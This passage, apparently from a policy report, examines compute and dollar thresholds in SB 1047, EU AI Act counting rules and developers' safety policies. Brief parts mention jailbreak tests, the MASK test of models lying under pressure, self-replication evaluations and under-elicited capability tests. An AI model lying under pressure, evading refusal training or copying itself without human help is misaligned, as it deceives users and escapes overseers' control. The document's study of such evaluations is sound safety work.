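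The high fine-tuning threshold helped startups that use open models more than the companies that release them. In an open letter described by Bloomberg Law, the AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, complained that developers have little control over a model once others have downloaded it. Opponents feared that Meta would stop releasing its models for this reason and leave startups with nothing to build on. The threshold didn't remove that worry, because the original developer would still have been partly responsible for models fine-tuned below it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations and would have been exempt, but a successor trained with three times as many could have been covered.

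The final text also contains what looks like a drafting error. It gave the original developer duties concerning "derivatives" of its model, but defined these to include a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy altered for a few thousand dollars, which is the case that had troubled the committee. The developer would still have had to consider whether its original model could materially enable a disaster, so the gap might not have mattered much in court.

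### The $500 million damage figure

One more dollar figure in the bill concerned the harms that developers had to guard against. The bill called them "critical harms", and they included

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
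- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The $500 million figure was in the bill by March, when "mass casualties" appeared only in the item on weapons. The Assembly committee added the phrase to the next two items in June, so that a cyberattack that killed many people but destroyed little property would count. The bill's drafters did not say why they chose that amount, or how many deaths make "mass casualties".

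The exact figure of $500 million would have mattered little to a developer testing a model before release, because nobody can predict the damage from a future cyberattack to within a factor of three. The clause on comparable harms made the threshold even less precise. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, written by a startup critical of the bill, objected that developers would face criminal liability for statements that depended on "an ambiguous definition of critical harm". Wiener removed the criminal penalties in August but kept the $500 million. The bill also indexed this figure to inflation, which is easier to defend than indexing the training costs, because the price of repairing a power station tends to rise with other prices.

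### Supporters and opponents

By August most people were describing the bill by its dollar figures. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published when the legislature passed the bill at the end of the month, described the covered systems as those "costing over $100 million to train" and did not mention 10^26. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, similarly told readers to ask whether they trained models with at least $100 million of compute, spent $10 million fine-tuning one, or rented out a very large cluster.

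Supporters thought these figures refuted the claim that the bill would hurt startups. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* argued that the bill was aimed at the largest companies, and noted that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all lobbying against it or belonged to groups that were. The supporters were right about the bill's direct duties, since a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford to write a safety plan. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, still maintained that the bill would harm smaller developers (Brice 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). Her argument has force only if the bill harmed them indirectly, by leading large companies to release fewer open models.

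A group of companies represented by the startup investor Y Combinator criticized the thresholds. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, their letter warned that "specific metrics" could quickly become arbitrary as new models appeared. The agency's power to update the compute figures partly addressed this concern, but the bill fixed the dollar figures permanently, apart from inflation, to satisfy companies like those that had signed the letter.

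Midha thought the $100 million condition had the same basic flaw as the 10^26 line, because both regulated models rather than harmful uses of them. Kagan had already answered this argument at the town hall, saying that the worst uses, such as terrorism, are already illegal, and that a law against them does not stop a terrorist organisation that has obtained a powerful model.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key issue in the debate was whether to set the threshold for regulation by a model's cost and number of computations, or to evaluate its actual risks regardless of size.

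Governor Gavin Newsom thought that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He thought the law should have considered whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

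The warning about small models is a sound criticism of any size threshold. Biden's order had partly allowed for it by setting a lower threshold for biological models, which Wiener did not copy. The April version of the bill came closer to meeting the objection than the September version, because its performance test would have covered smaller models as they caught up with the 10^26 models of 2024. Wiener removed that test to satisfy startups. However, the test would not have caught a specialised model that scores badly on general benchmarks but is very good at designing viruses.

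Newsom's other complaint is weaker. A large general model that summarises emails for one customer can help another plan a cyberattack, so a model can be dangerous even if its most common uses are harmless. Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers are allowed to build such systems unsafely, the government cannot enforce restrictions on how people use them. Rules based on use also come too late once someone has stolen or downloaded a model.

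Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Wiener and the sponsors had no such analysis to justify either 10^26 operations or $100 million, and the committee had admitted that models of that size might be harmless. But Newsom did not name a better measure that developers could apply before training a model, when the bill's first duties began. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* reports that Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Wiener's 2025 bill kept 10^26 but measured a developer's size by its revenue instead of its training costs.

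## How exactly training compute can be counted

A law that applies above 10^25 operations works only if developers and officials get roughly the same count. Once they agree on which operations to include, a developer can usually estimate its total to within a few tens of per cent. Deciding what to include is harder, and some choices change the total tenfold.

### Two methods for the same training run

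The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July describe two methods. The first works from the model's design. For most language models it comes down to the rule of 6 × parameters × training tokens. The second works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × top speed per chip × utilisation

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to try both. The first method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues made a more detailed count that includes attention and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For the second method, Meta reports that the model took 30.84 million hours of H100 time, and Nvidia gives the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic as 989 trillion FLOP per second. At the 41% utilisation Meta reported for most of the run, that makes

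(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

or 19% more than the first method. Meta's figure is the total chip time for the model, so it probably includes later stages of training and hours when the chips did little useful work. Breakdowns explain only a small part of the gap, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours lowered Meta's utilisation by about 1%. The two totals would match if utilisation averaged 35% over all the hours.

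An outsider who knew the chip time would still have to guess the utilisation. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. An outsider could also guess wrong about whether the training used 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, and the H100's top speed is twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

| How the total for Llama 3.1 405B is calculated | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
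| Detailed count with attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Chip time at 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Chip time at 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Chip time at 41%, wrongly assuming 8-bit arithmetic | 9.0 × 10^25 |

The last mistake would put the model just short of the American line of 10^26.

For 23 models whose developers published the necessary details, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They wanted developers to report both results and regulators to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. (Their annex says harmonic mean instead, but for a 1.4-fold gap this changes the answer by only about 1%.)

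The Commission did not adopt this. A developer may use any method as long as the result is, in its "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and it must write down its assumptions. So a developer with a gap like Meta's could get 9 × 10^24 from the first method and 1.07 × 10^25 from the second. Both figures satisfy the 30% rule, but only the second triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

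The gap can be much larger than 1.4, judging by one of the European Commission's examples. The Commission lists an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, calculated from 370,000 hours of H100 time at an assumed 50% utilisation. A model of that size would need 108 trillion tokens to reach this total by the first method, three times as many as any other language model on the list. Either the real utilisation was far below 50% or the chips spent much of their time on something other than adjusting those billion parameters. The example was meant to justify the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, but with 15 trillion tokens the first method would put the model below it, at 9 × 10^22.

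### Operations inside the training run

The Commission defines training compute slightly differently for each of the two EU thresholds. For an ordinary general-purpose model, a developer counts only the operations that contribute directly to adjusting the parameters. To find out whether a model is above 10^25 operations, the developer has to count "cumulative" compute, which as a general rule means everything that contributed to the model's capabilities.

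To save memory during training, developers often discard some of the intermediate results of each prediction and calculate them again when they are needed to adjust the parameters. In the extreme case the computer repeats the whole prediction step, which accounts for 2 of the 6 operations per parameter and token, so the total rises by a third. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, recommends leaving these repeated operations out of the count because they add nothing to what the model can do. The Commission leaves them out too. A developer using the hardware method has to take care not to count them, because the chips' running time includes them.

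All three sets of proposals count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues explain that two models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well, whatever the precision. This method is simple and removes the twofold ambiguity that Biden's order and the Commerce Department left in the threshold for clusters. It also means a company that switches to 8-bit arithmetic reaches a threshold in about half the time on the same chips.

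Training compute is harder to count for models that use much coarser arithmetic. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each parameter in about one bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that for such models the 6 in the usual rule might fall to 0.16, a 38-fold reduction. They base this on energy use, which is 0.20 picojoules for BitNet's arithmetic and 7.66 for the standard kind. But an addition is one operation however little energy it uses, so the 0.16 conflicts with their own principle of counting all operations equally. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained a model mostly with whole numbers might argue that the threshold did not apply, whereas Biden's order covered both integer and floating-point operations.

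Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model can cause a larger error, because the model uses only some of them on each token. If it uses a tenth of them, counting them all overstates the training compute tenfold. The developer knows how many parameters the model uses per token, but outsiders often don't.

Failed runs are the largest item that everyone agrees to exclude. When Clark converted the thresholds into dollars, he added 50% for bugs and failed runs. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out every version that a developer discards, because nothing from it goes into the final model. The Commission excludes compute for testing the finished model and for research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". These exclusions suit developers because they lower the total. They are also reasonable if the total is meant to predict a model's abilities, since the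 compute used in failed experiments reflects a company's budget much more than the abilities of the model it eventually sells.

### Synthetic data, reinforcement learning and distillation

When Biden signed his order and the EU agreed its Act, pre-training, the initial run, took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now use more compute in the stages around it, and that compute is much harder to count.

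Synthetic data is text that another AI model has written. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including for samples the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count all 100. Suppose the model writing the text is as large as the one in training. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the developer keeps one sample in ten, it uses 20 operations per parameter to generate each token it keeps. If a fifth of the training data were generated this way, counting those operations would raise the total by two thirds.

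*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft guidelines, asked the Commission to drop this requirement. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic data set and cannot work out how much compute went into the part they do use. Erben and colleagues also preferred to exclude reusable synthetic data, so that companies that generate their own data would be treated the same as companies that buy it. The Commission could not easily agree, because recital 111 of the Act names synthetic data generation as part of cumulative compute. It did make an exception for publicly accessible data, so a developer could lower its official total by publishing its data set, though competitors could then use the data too.

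Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. After pre-training, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts can take far more computing than the adjustments. Erben and colleagues give an extreme example from 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of 540 to 1. Erben and colleagues would count the computing used for both, because the moves depend on the model's state when it chose them and would be of little use for training a different model.

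The share of compute used in these later stages varies widely. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason through problems step by step, they put the later stages at about 20% of the total. They propose that, unless the regulator asks, developers need not track in detail any techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. They chose 20% by rounding up the error that remains after averaging the two counting methods. That is a sensible allowance for measurement error, but the stage that made DeepSeek-R1 a reasoning model would fall right around the cutoff for detailed tracking.

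In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distilling an existing model can cut the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. It recommends that the EU and the United States account for this reduction when they apply their thresholds. A small model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then count as 2 × 10^25. A few months later, the European Commission instead excluded the compute used to train the larger model.

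There are good arguments both for and against counting a large model's training compute towards the smaller models distilled from it. A developer can distil one large model into many small ones, and adding the large model's full compute to each would exaggerate what they can do. No one knows how to work out what share of the large model's training a particular small model has benefited from. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates of compute savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them. But if the large model's compute is left out, a small model can fall well below the threshold despite having nearly the abilities of a model above it.

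*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) describes California's 2025 law, SB 53, as applying to companies that train a model above the 10^26 threshold. Curl warns that a developer could get round the law by training a large model and distilling it into a smaller one under the threshold, but training the large model would already bring the company under the law. A different company that distilled someone else's model would have a better chance of avoiding it.

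Different ways of counting combined models can also change the total tenfold. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest part, 10^25 FLOP, because joining existing models tends to add little new ability. They concede that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train all the combined parts, which makes 10^26 FLOP. The EU threshold is "greater than" 10^25 FLOP, so the model exceeds it under the Commission's method but not under Erben and colleagues' method.

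### Fine-tuning a model that another company trained

SB 53, the law that followed Wiener's vetoed bill, counts compute from the initial training and from later fine-tuning or other modifications, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Curl points out that Airbnb, the holiday rental company, extensively uses Qwen, an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, all of Qwen's training compute would count toward Airbnb's total under this rule. Airbnb's revenue is large enough for the law's strictest duties, so it might technically count as a developer of frontier AI.

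Neither Airbnb nor California could easily find out, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used. The first counting method gives an idea of what it would take. The largest training set among the Commission's examples is 36 trillion tokens, and with that much data

10^26 ÷ (6 × 3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 4.6 × 10^11

so a model would need about 460 billion active parameters to reach 10^26. Airbnb's own fine-tuning would add very little to that. Whether the company fell under the law would depend almost entirely on what Alibaba had done.

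Counting only a company's own fine-tuning would instead cover too few companies. Curl says Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which sell coding tools, legal software and chatbots, could build on open models to offer near-frontier abilities with little oversight. He proposes a compromise that counts all the compute but limits the law to companies with a substantial AI business. This would exempt Airbnb, but officials would have to decide what "substantial" means, which would reduce the certainty that was the main reason for using a number.

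The same lack of information affects the EU's one-third rule for modified models. The *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* submission noted that developers have to disclose their compute to regulators but not to the companies that build on their models. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the final guidelines include fixed thresholds for modifiers who cannot know or estimate the original model's compute. The submission also objected to a draft rule that would have added the original model's compute to the modifier's. Under that rule, a small company could have pushed a model just below 10^25 over the threshold with a trivial change, and might have skipped a minor safety improvement to avoid doing so.

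For the American threshold, Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They found that fine-tuning raised a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it used 14.4% of that compute. Their fraction is lower than the EU's third or the 25% that was briefly in SB 1047, and it is better supported, since neither of those came with a published measurement. Still, a 2% average gain is a small basis for a threshold, and averages can hide large gains on particular tasks. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning with about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%. A developer could make a similar improvement in a dangerous skill and remain far below any of these fractions.

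Biden's order had no rules for counting compute. It referred to a model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations, and Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether that included fine-tuning or model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of the compute, so at the upper end an expanded model is equivalent to one trained from scratch with four times as much. Neither the order nor the AI Act counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can replace about 100 times more training compute.

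### Why the thresholds are powers of ten

Almost every compute threshold is a power of ten, such as 10^23, 10^25 or 10^26. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 is a rare exception, and even that is about a third of 10^26. Nobody who set these figures has explained why they are round, so the reasons have to be inferred. Researchers plot compute on scales where each gridline is ten times the last, and powers of ten are easy to remember and copy. More importantly, a drafter who chose a more precise figure, such as 1.7 × 10^25, would have had to explain it, and nothing known about the link between compute and danger would justify that precision.

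The European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models is the only one whose rounding is visible. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, with a median of about 1.6 × 10^23, which the Commission rounded down to 10^23. Its earlier figure was 10^22, but it raised this tenfold after removing a few smaller models trained by academic groups and non-profits from its list of examples. The Commission explains in a footnote that it came to consider these models unrepresentative.

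The AI Act treats 10^25 as an exact threshold, although a scientist who writes 10^25 with no other digits usually means something between about 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. A developer who exceeds the threshold by even one operation has two weeks to notify the Commission. Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which could have been rounded from anything between 0.95 and 1.05 × 10^25, so it is impossible to tell from the published figure whether the model was above the threshold.

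One way to judge how much these errors matter is to convert them into time. Erben and colleagues put the growth of frontier training compute at four- to fivefold a year. The time in which compute grows by a given factor is

months = 12 × ln(factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

The table also includes Epoch AI's stated uncertainty about its estimates, which is a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent models whose developers disclose little.

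| Error or difference | Factor | Months at fivefold growth | Months at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximations the Frontier Model Forum allows | 1.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error the EU allows | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Average gap between the two methods | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI's usual uncertainty | 2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Epoch AI's uncertainty for undisclosed models | 5 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| One power of ten | 10 | 17.2 | 19.9 |

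If a threshold is meant to catch frontier developers as they grow, a counting error equal to two or three months of growth hardly matters, since drafting and passing a law takes longer than that. A tenfold error is more serious. GPT-4, the first known model above 10^25, came out 23 months before Grok-3, the first known model above 10^26. If a developer's training runs are not growing, however, even a 30% miscount near the threshold may leave it on the wrong side for years.

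The errors in the upper half of the table apply to developers with access to their own records, while Epoch AI's apply to outsiders. Regulators are somewhere in between. Ansari observes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on what developers report, and that none can check it independently by technical means. H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they would be a weak defence against a developer determined to cheat. Wouter Seinen, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, says in its *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* that it is unclear how the Commission plans to audit the computing behind a model. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two methods and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. That would probably expose a tenfold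 understatement, but a good training method could explain an apparent twofold or threefold gap.

### Whether the line needs to be more precise

Every legal threshold needs an exact value, even when the reasons for it are approximate. A speed limit has to be a number, for example, even though nobody can show that driving becomes dangerous at one particular speed. The case for an exact value is stronger when crossing the threshold only starts an inquiry, as Heim and Koessler recommend. If a harmless model falls just above such a threshold, its developer faces some paperwork and an assessment. The EU also lets the developer or the Commission challenge the result.

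A second defence is that errors rarely change the outcome because few models are close to a threshold. Erben and colleagues make a version of this argument: mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 for one of 4 × 10^25 matters little if thresholds are a factor of ten apart. That is true in their example because both figures are above the EU threshold. But the same twofold error would put a run of 8 × 10^24 above the threshold, so the presumption would apply when it shouldn't.

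More than a third of the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were close enough to the 10^25 threshold for an ordinary estimation error to put them on the wrong side of it, and there will be more such models if the number of models grows as Kumar and Manning forecast. Some developers may also aim to stay just below a threshold, and the freedom to choose a counting method makes that easier.

Training compute also differs from speed in that developers can disagree about what to count. A driver and a police officer may disagree by a few kilometres an hour, but they agree on what speed is. Two developers with identical models can report totals that differ tenfold if one counts every part of a combined model and the other counts only the largest. Rules on what to count would address this discrepancy, but adding a second digit to the threshold would not. The EU now has such rules, but only as guidelines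 that do not bind developers, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what "cumulative" means.

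## Test intervals and test scores in developers' safety policies

AI developers have also set thresholds for themselves. In a safety policy, a developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises to test its models for them. One example is the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If a model has one of these abilities, or seems close to it, the developer adds safeguards before releasing it. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and protection against model theft.

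Anthropic published the first such safety policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and twelve companies had done so by the following March, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The policies contain few numbers, and most of those set how often to test a model or what score counts as a warning. By late 2026 the developers had dropped most of these numbers.

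### How often to test

Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and also every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. A developer that doubles its training compute and gets twice as much out of each operation has increased its effective compute fourfold. The three-month rule covered improvements from fine-tuning and better tools, which need little extra compute.

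The policy also called for a safety buffer: Anthropic was to set its warning line low enough that a model just under it would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose a model with 10^25 FLOP of effective compute scores just under the line. The danger should then begin above 6 × 10^25, and Anthropic has to test again at 4 × 10^25. The buffer was sixfold because it had to be larger than the fourfold gap between tests, but Anthropic's later accounts of the rule do not explain why that gap was fourfold.

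Other developers chose different multiples. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The South Korean internet company Naver used the same two figures that year and probably took them from Google DeepMind.

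The next table shows how long each increase would take. It assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and that better methods each year multiply its effect by 3 (Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate) or 10 (Epoch AI's best guess in 2026).

| Growth in effective compute that triggers a test | Months, if methods improve 3-fold a year | Months, if methods improve 10-fold a year |
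|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic, 2023) | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 6-fold (Google DeepMind and Naver, 2024) | 7.9 | 5.5 |

On these figures, Anthropic would usually have reached the three-month deadline before the fourfold increase. The buffer was also thin, since after the test at fourfold growth a further 1.5-fold increase, or less than two months of growth, would have brought the model to the danger line.

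Anthropic found both rules hard to follow. In its log of policy updates (2026), the company reports that it finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Setting a buffer means predicting what a model with six times the effective compute could do. Anthropic's methods did not allow it to predict this with confidence, so it relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead.

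In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and extended the three months to six. It wrote in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the shorter interval had made teams run frequent tests when they should have been improving them. The evidence supports this explanation, since some of the early tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An Anthropic employee who commented on the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* admitted "significant under-elicitation", meaning that the tests had understated what the models could do, but thought the models were too far from the thresholds for it to matter. The post itself raised a different worry, that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, when it could have promised one at least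 every six months.

Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, but kept the interval in months. Under version 3.4, still current on 2 December 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, a judgement that replaces the multiple of compute.

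Naver's rule lasted about two years. The company promised to assess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Naver (2024) explained that compute could indicate capability because larger systems usually perform better. But the rule made sense only as a limit on compute, because using six times the compute doesn't make a model perform six times better. By Kaplan and colleagues' power law, it lowers the model's prediction errors by about 9%.

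Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) has no testing interval or multiple. Naver now sorts its services by how they are used and how much harm they could do, and assesses the riskiest before launch. It explains the change by saying that a service may combine several models, some from other companies, and that the same model can be safe in one service and risky in another. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, was another reason for the change. These are good reasons for a search company to assess its services, but they don't explain why Naver stopped promising regular tests of its own largest models.

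### Scores that trigger action

Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, set an unusually exact trigger for safety testing in July 2024. If one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from programming competitions, Magic would put a full set of tests for dangerous abilities in place before developing the model much further or releasing it. Magic chose the figure because the best public models scored just below 50%. The threshold therefore marked where Magic would overtake those models, and Magic did not claim that a model became dangerous at that score.

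For a small company, this is a sensible way to postpone expensive tests until they are likely to find something. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, also starts with a threshold for general capability. But a fixed score goes out of date, as a fixed number of operations does. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported about 66% on LiveCodeBench for DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but six months after Magic chose its 50% threshold, that score no longer marked the frontier. No later version of Magic's policy is known.

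xAI went further and set scores that its models had to meet before release. The risk management framework that xAI (2025) published in August of that year contains two limits:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", questions about biology and chemistry that xAI chose with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- It must have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

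xAI described the tests but gave no reason for either value. One in 20 sounds strict, but what it means depends on the questions and on how persistent the user is. If each rewording of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a user would have a better than even chance of success after 14 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse one question every time and answer another every time. An average of 5% could therefore hide a few dangerous questions that the model always answers.

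A test score also depends on how the answers are graded. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a related test of refusals, in which the company wrote thousands of harmful requests in six languages and had another AI model judge whether Grok had properly refused. It repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the newer model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even with jailbreaks, so a limit of 1 in 60 might have been achievable by then.

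The limit on dishonesty is harder to defend. A model could lie in 49% of MASK's cases and pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. xAI had offered the test as evidence about loss of control, arguing only that a tendency to deceive might make it more likely.

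xAI also did not enforce the limit in its first difficult case, a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. When it released the model, xAI wrote that the MASK results were not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The same critic pointed out that the framework made no exception for coding models, and that xAI had also not reported whether it met the 1-in-20 limit.

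Neither limit appears in the acceptance criteria of the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. The company now promises to judge whether risks are acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security", but does not give the size of the margin. The 2025 version named four public tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. In the new one, xAI says only that it "may" use public and internal tests. xAI gave no reason for dropping the numbers. The new framework's footnotes refer to the code of practice written under the EU's AI Act, and much of its new vocabulary follows that code, so xAI probably made the changes more to comply with European rules than because of any finding about the old limits. xAI now promises a full assessment at least once a year, with smaller ones at times such as a new release. At the slower growth rate in the table, effective compute would rise 15-fold in a year.

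### Thresholds in words

The largest developers mostly describe dangerous abilities in words. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind's first framework described a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats.

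Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model reaches the first if it can "significantly help" people with something like an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few experts able to design a new weapon.

The footnotes to Anthropic's second threshold include rough numbers. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars, and there might be hundreds of suitable experts in the world. Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI compares its novices with people using the tools of 2021. Fixing the date matters because a developer that compared each new model with last year's might never find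 a large increase in danger.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI describes a model that removes existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. In August 2025 xAI relied on ordinary refusals to prevent misuse because outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional. By June 2026 it said that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in finding targets and developing attacks. Neither version of xAI's policy contains a numerical limit for cyber skills, so an outsider cannot tell from them at what point its assessment changed. Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold.

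A threshold defined in words, such as "significant help to a novice", has the advantage of describing the danger itself and staying meaningful as models improve. But as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes, the companies in Seoul also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. That requires deciding how much help is significant, and developers make that decision when they design their tests.

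### How words become numbers

Developers usually run several tests in each area and weigh the results together, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Each test needs a pass mark. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, included a set of tasks for judging whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The low bar for each task is easy to justify, since a program that fails can try again, but the choice of half the tasks is more arbitrary.

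Another common cutoff is a human expert's score. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the four tests xAI named in 2025, asks about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in April 2025, so it would already have crossed a cutoff set at the experts' average. A high score on written questions doesn't prove that a novice with the model could grow a virus, so developers also run trials with people.

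Anthropic published one such trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

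| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the model raised scores by no more than 2.8 times, and significantly higher if it raised them by 5 times or more. Anthropic said it based these cutoffs on threat modelling, which estimated how much a given amount of help would add to the expected harm from attacks. It did not publish the calculation, but warned that the result depended on many uncertain quantities and was extremely sensitive to small changes in them.

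The control group scored 25%, so the lower cutoff corresponds to a score of 70% and the upper one to 125%. Even perfect plans from every participant would have scored only 100%, a fourfold improvement, so this trial could never have shown that a model exceeded the upper cutoff.

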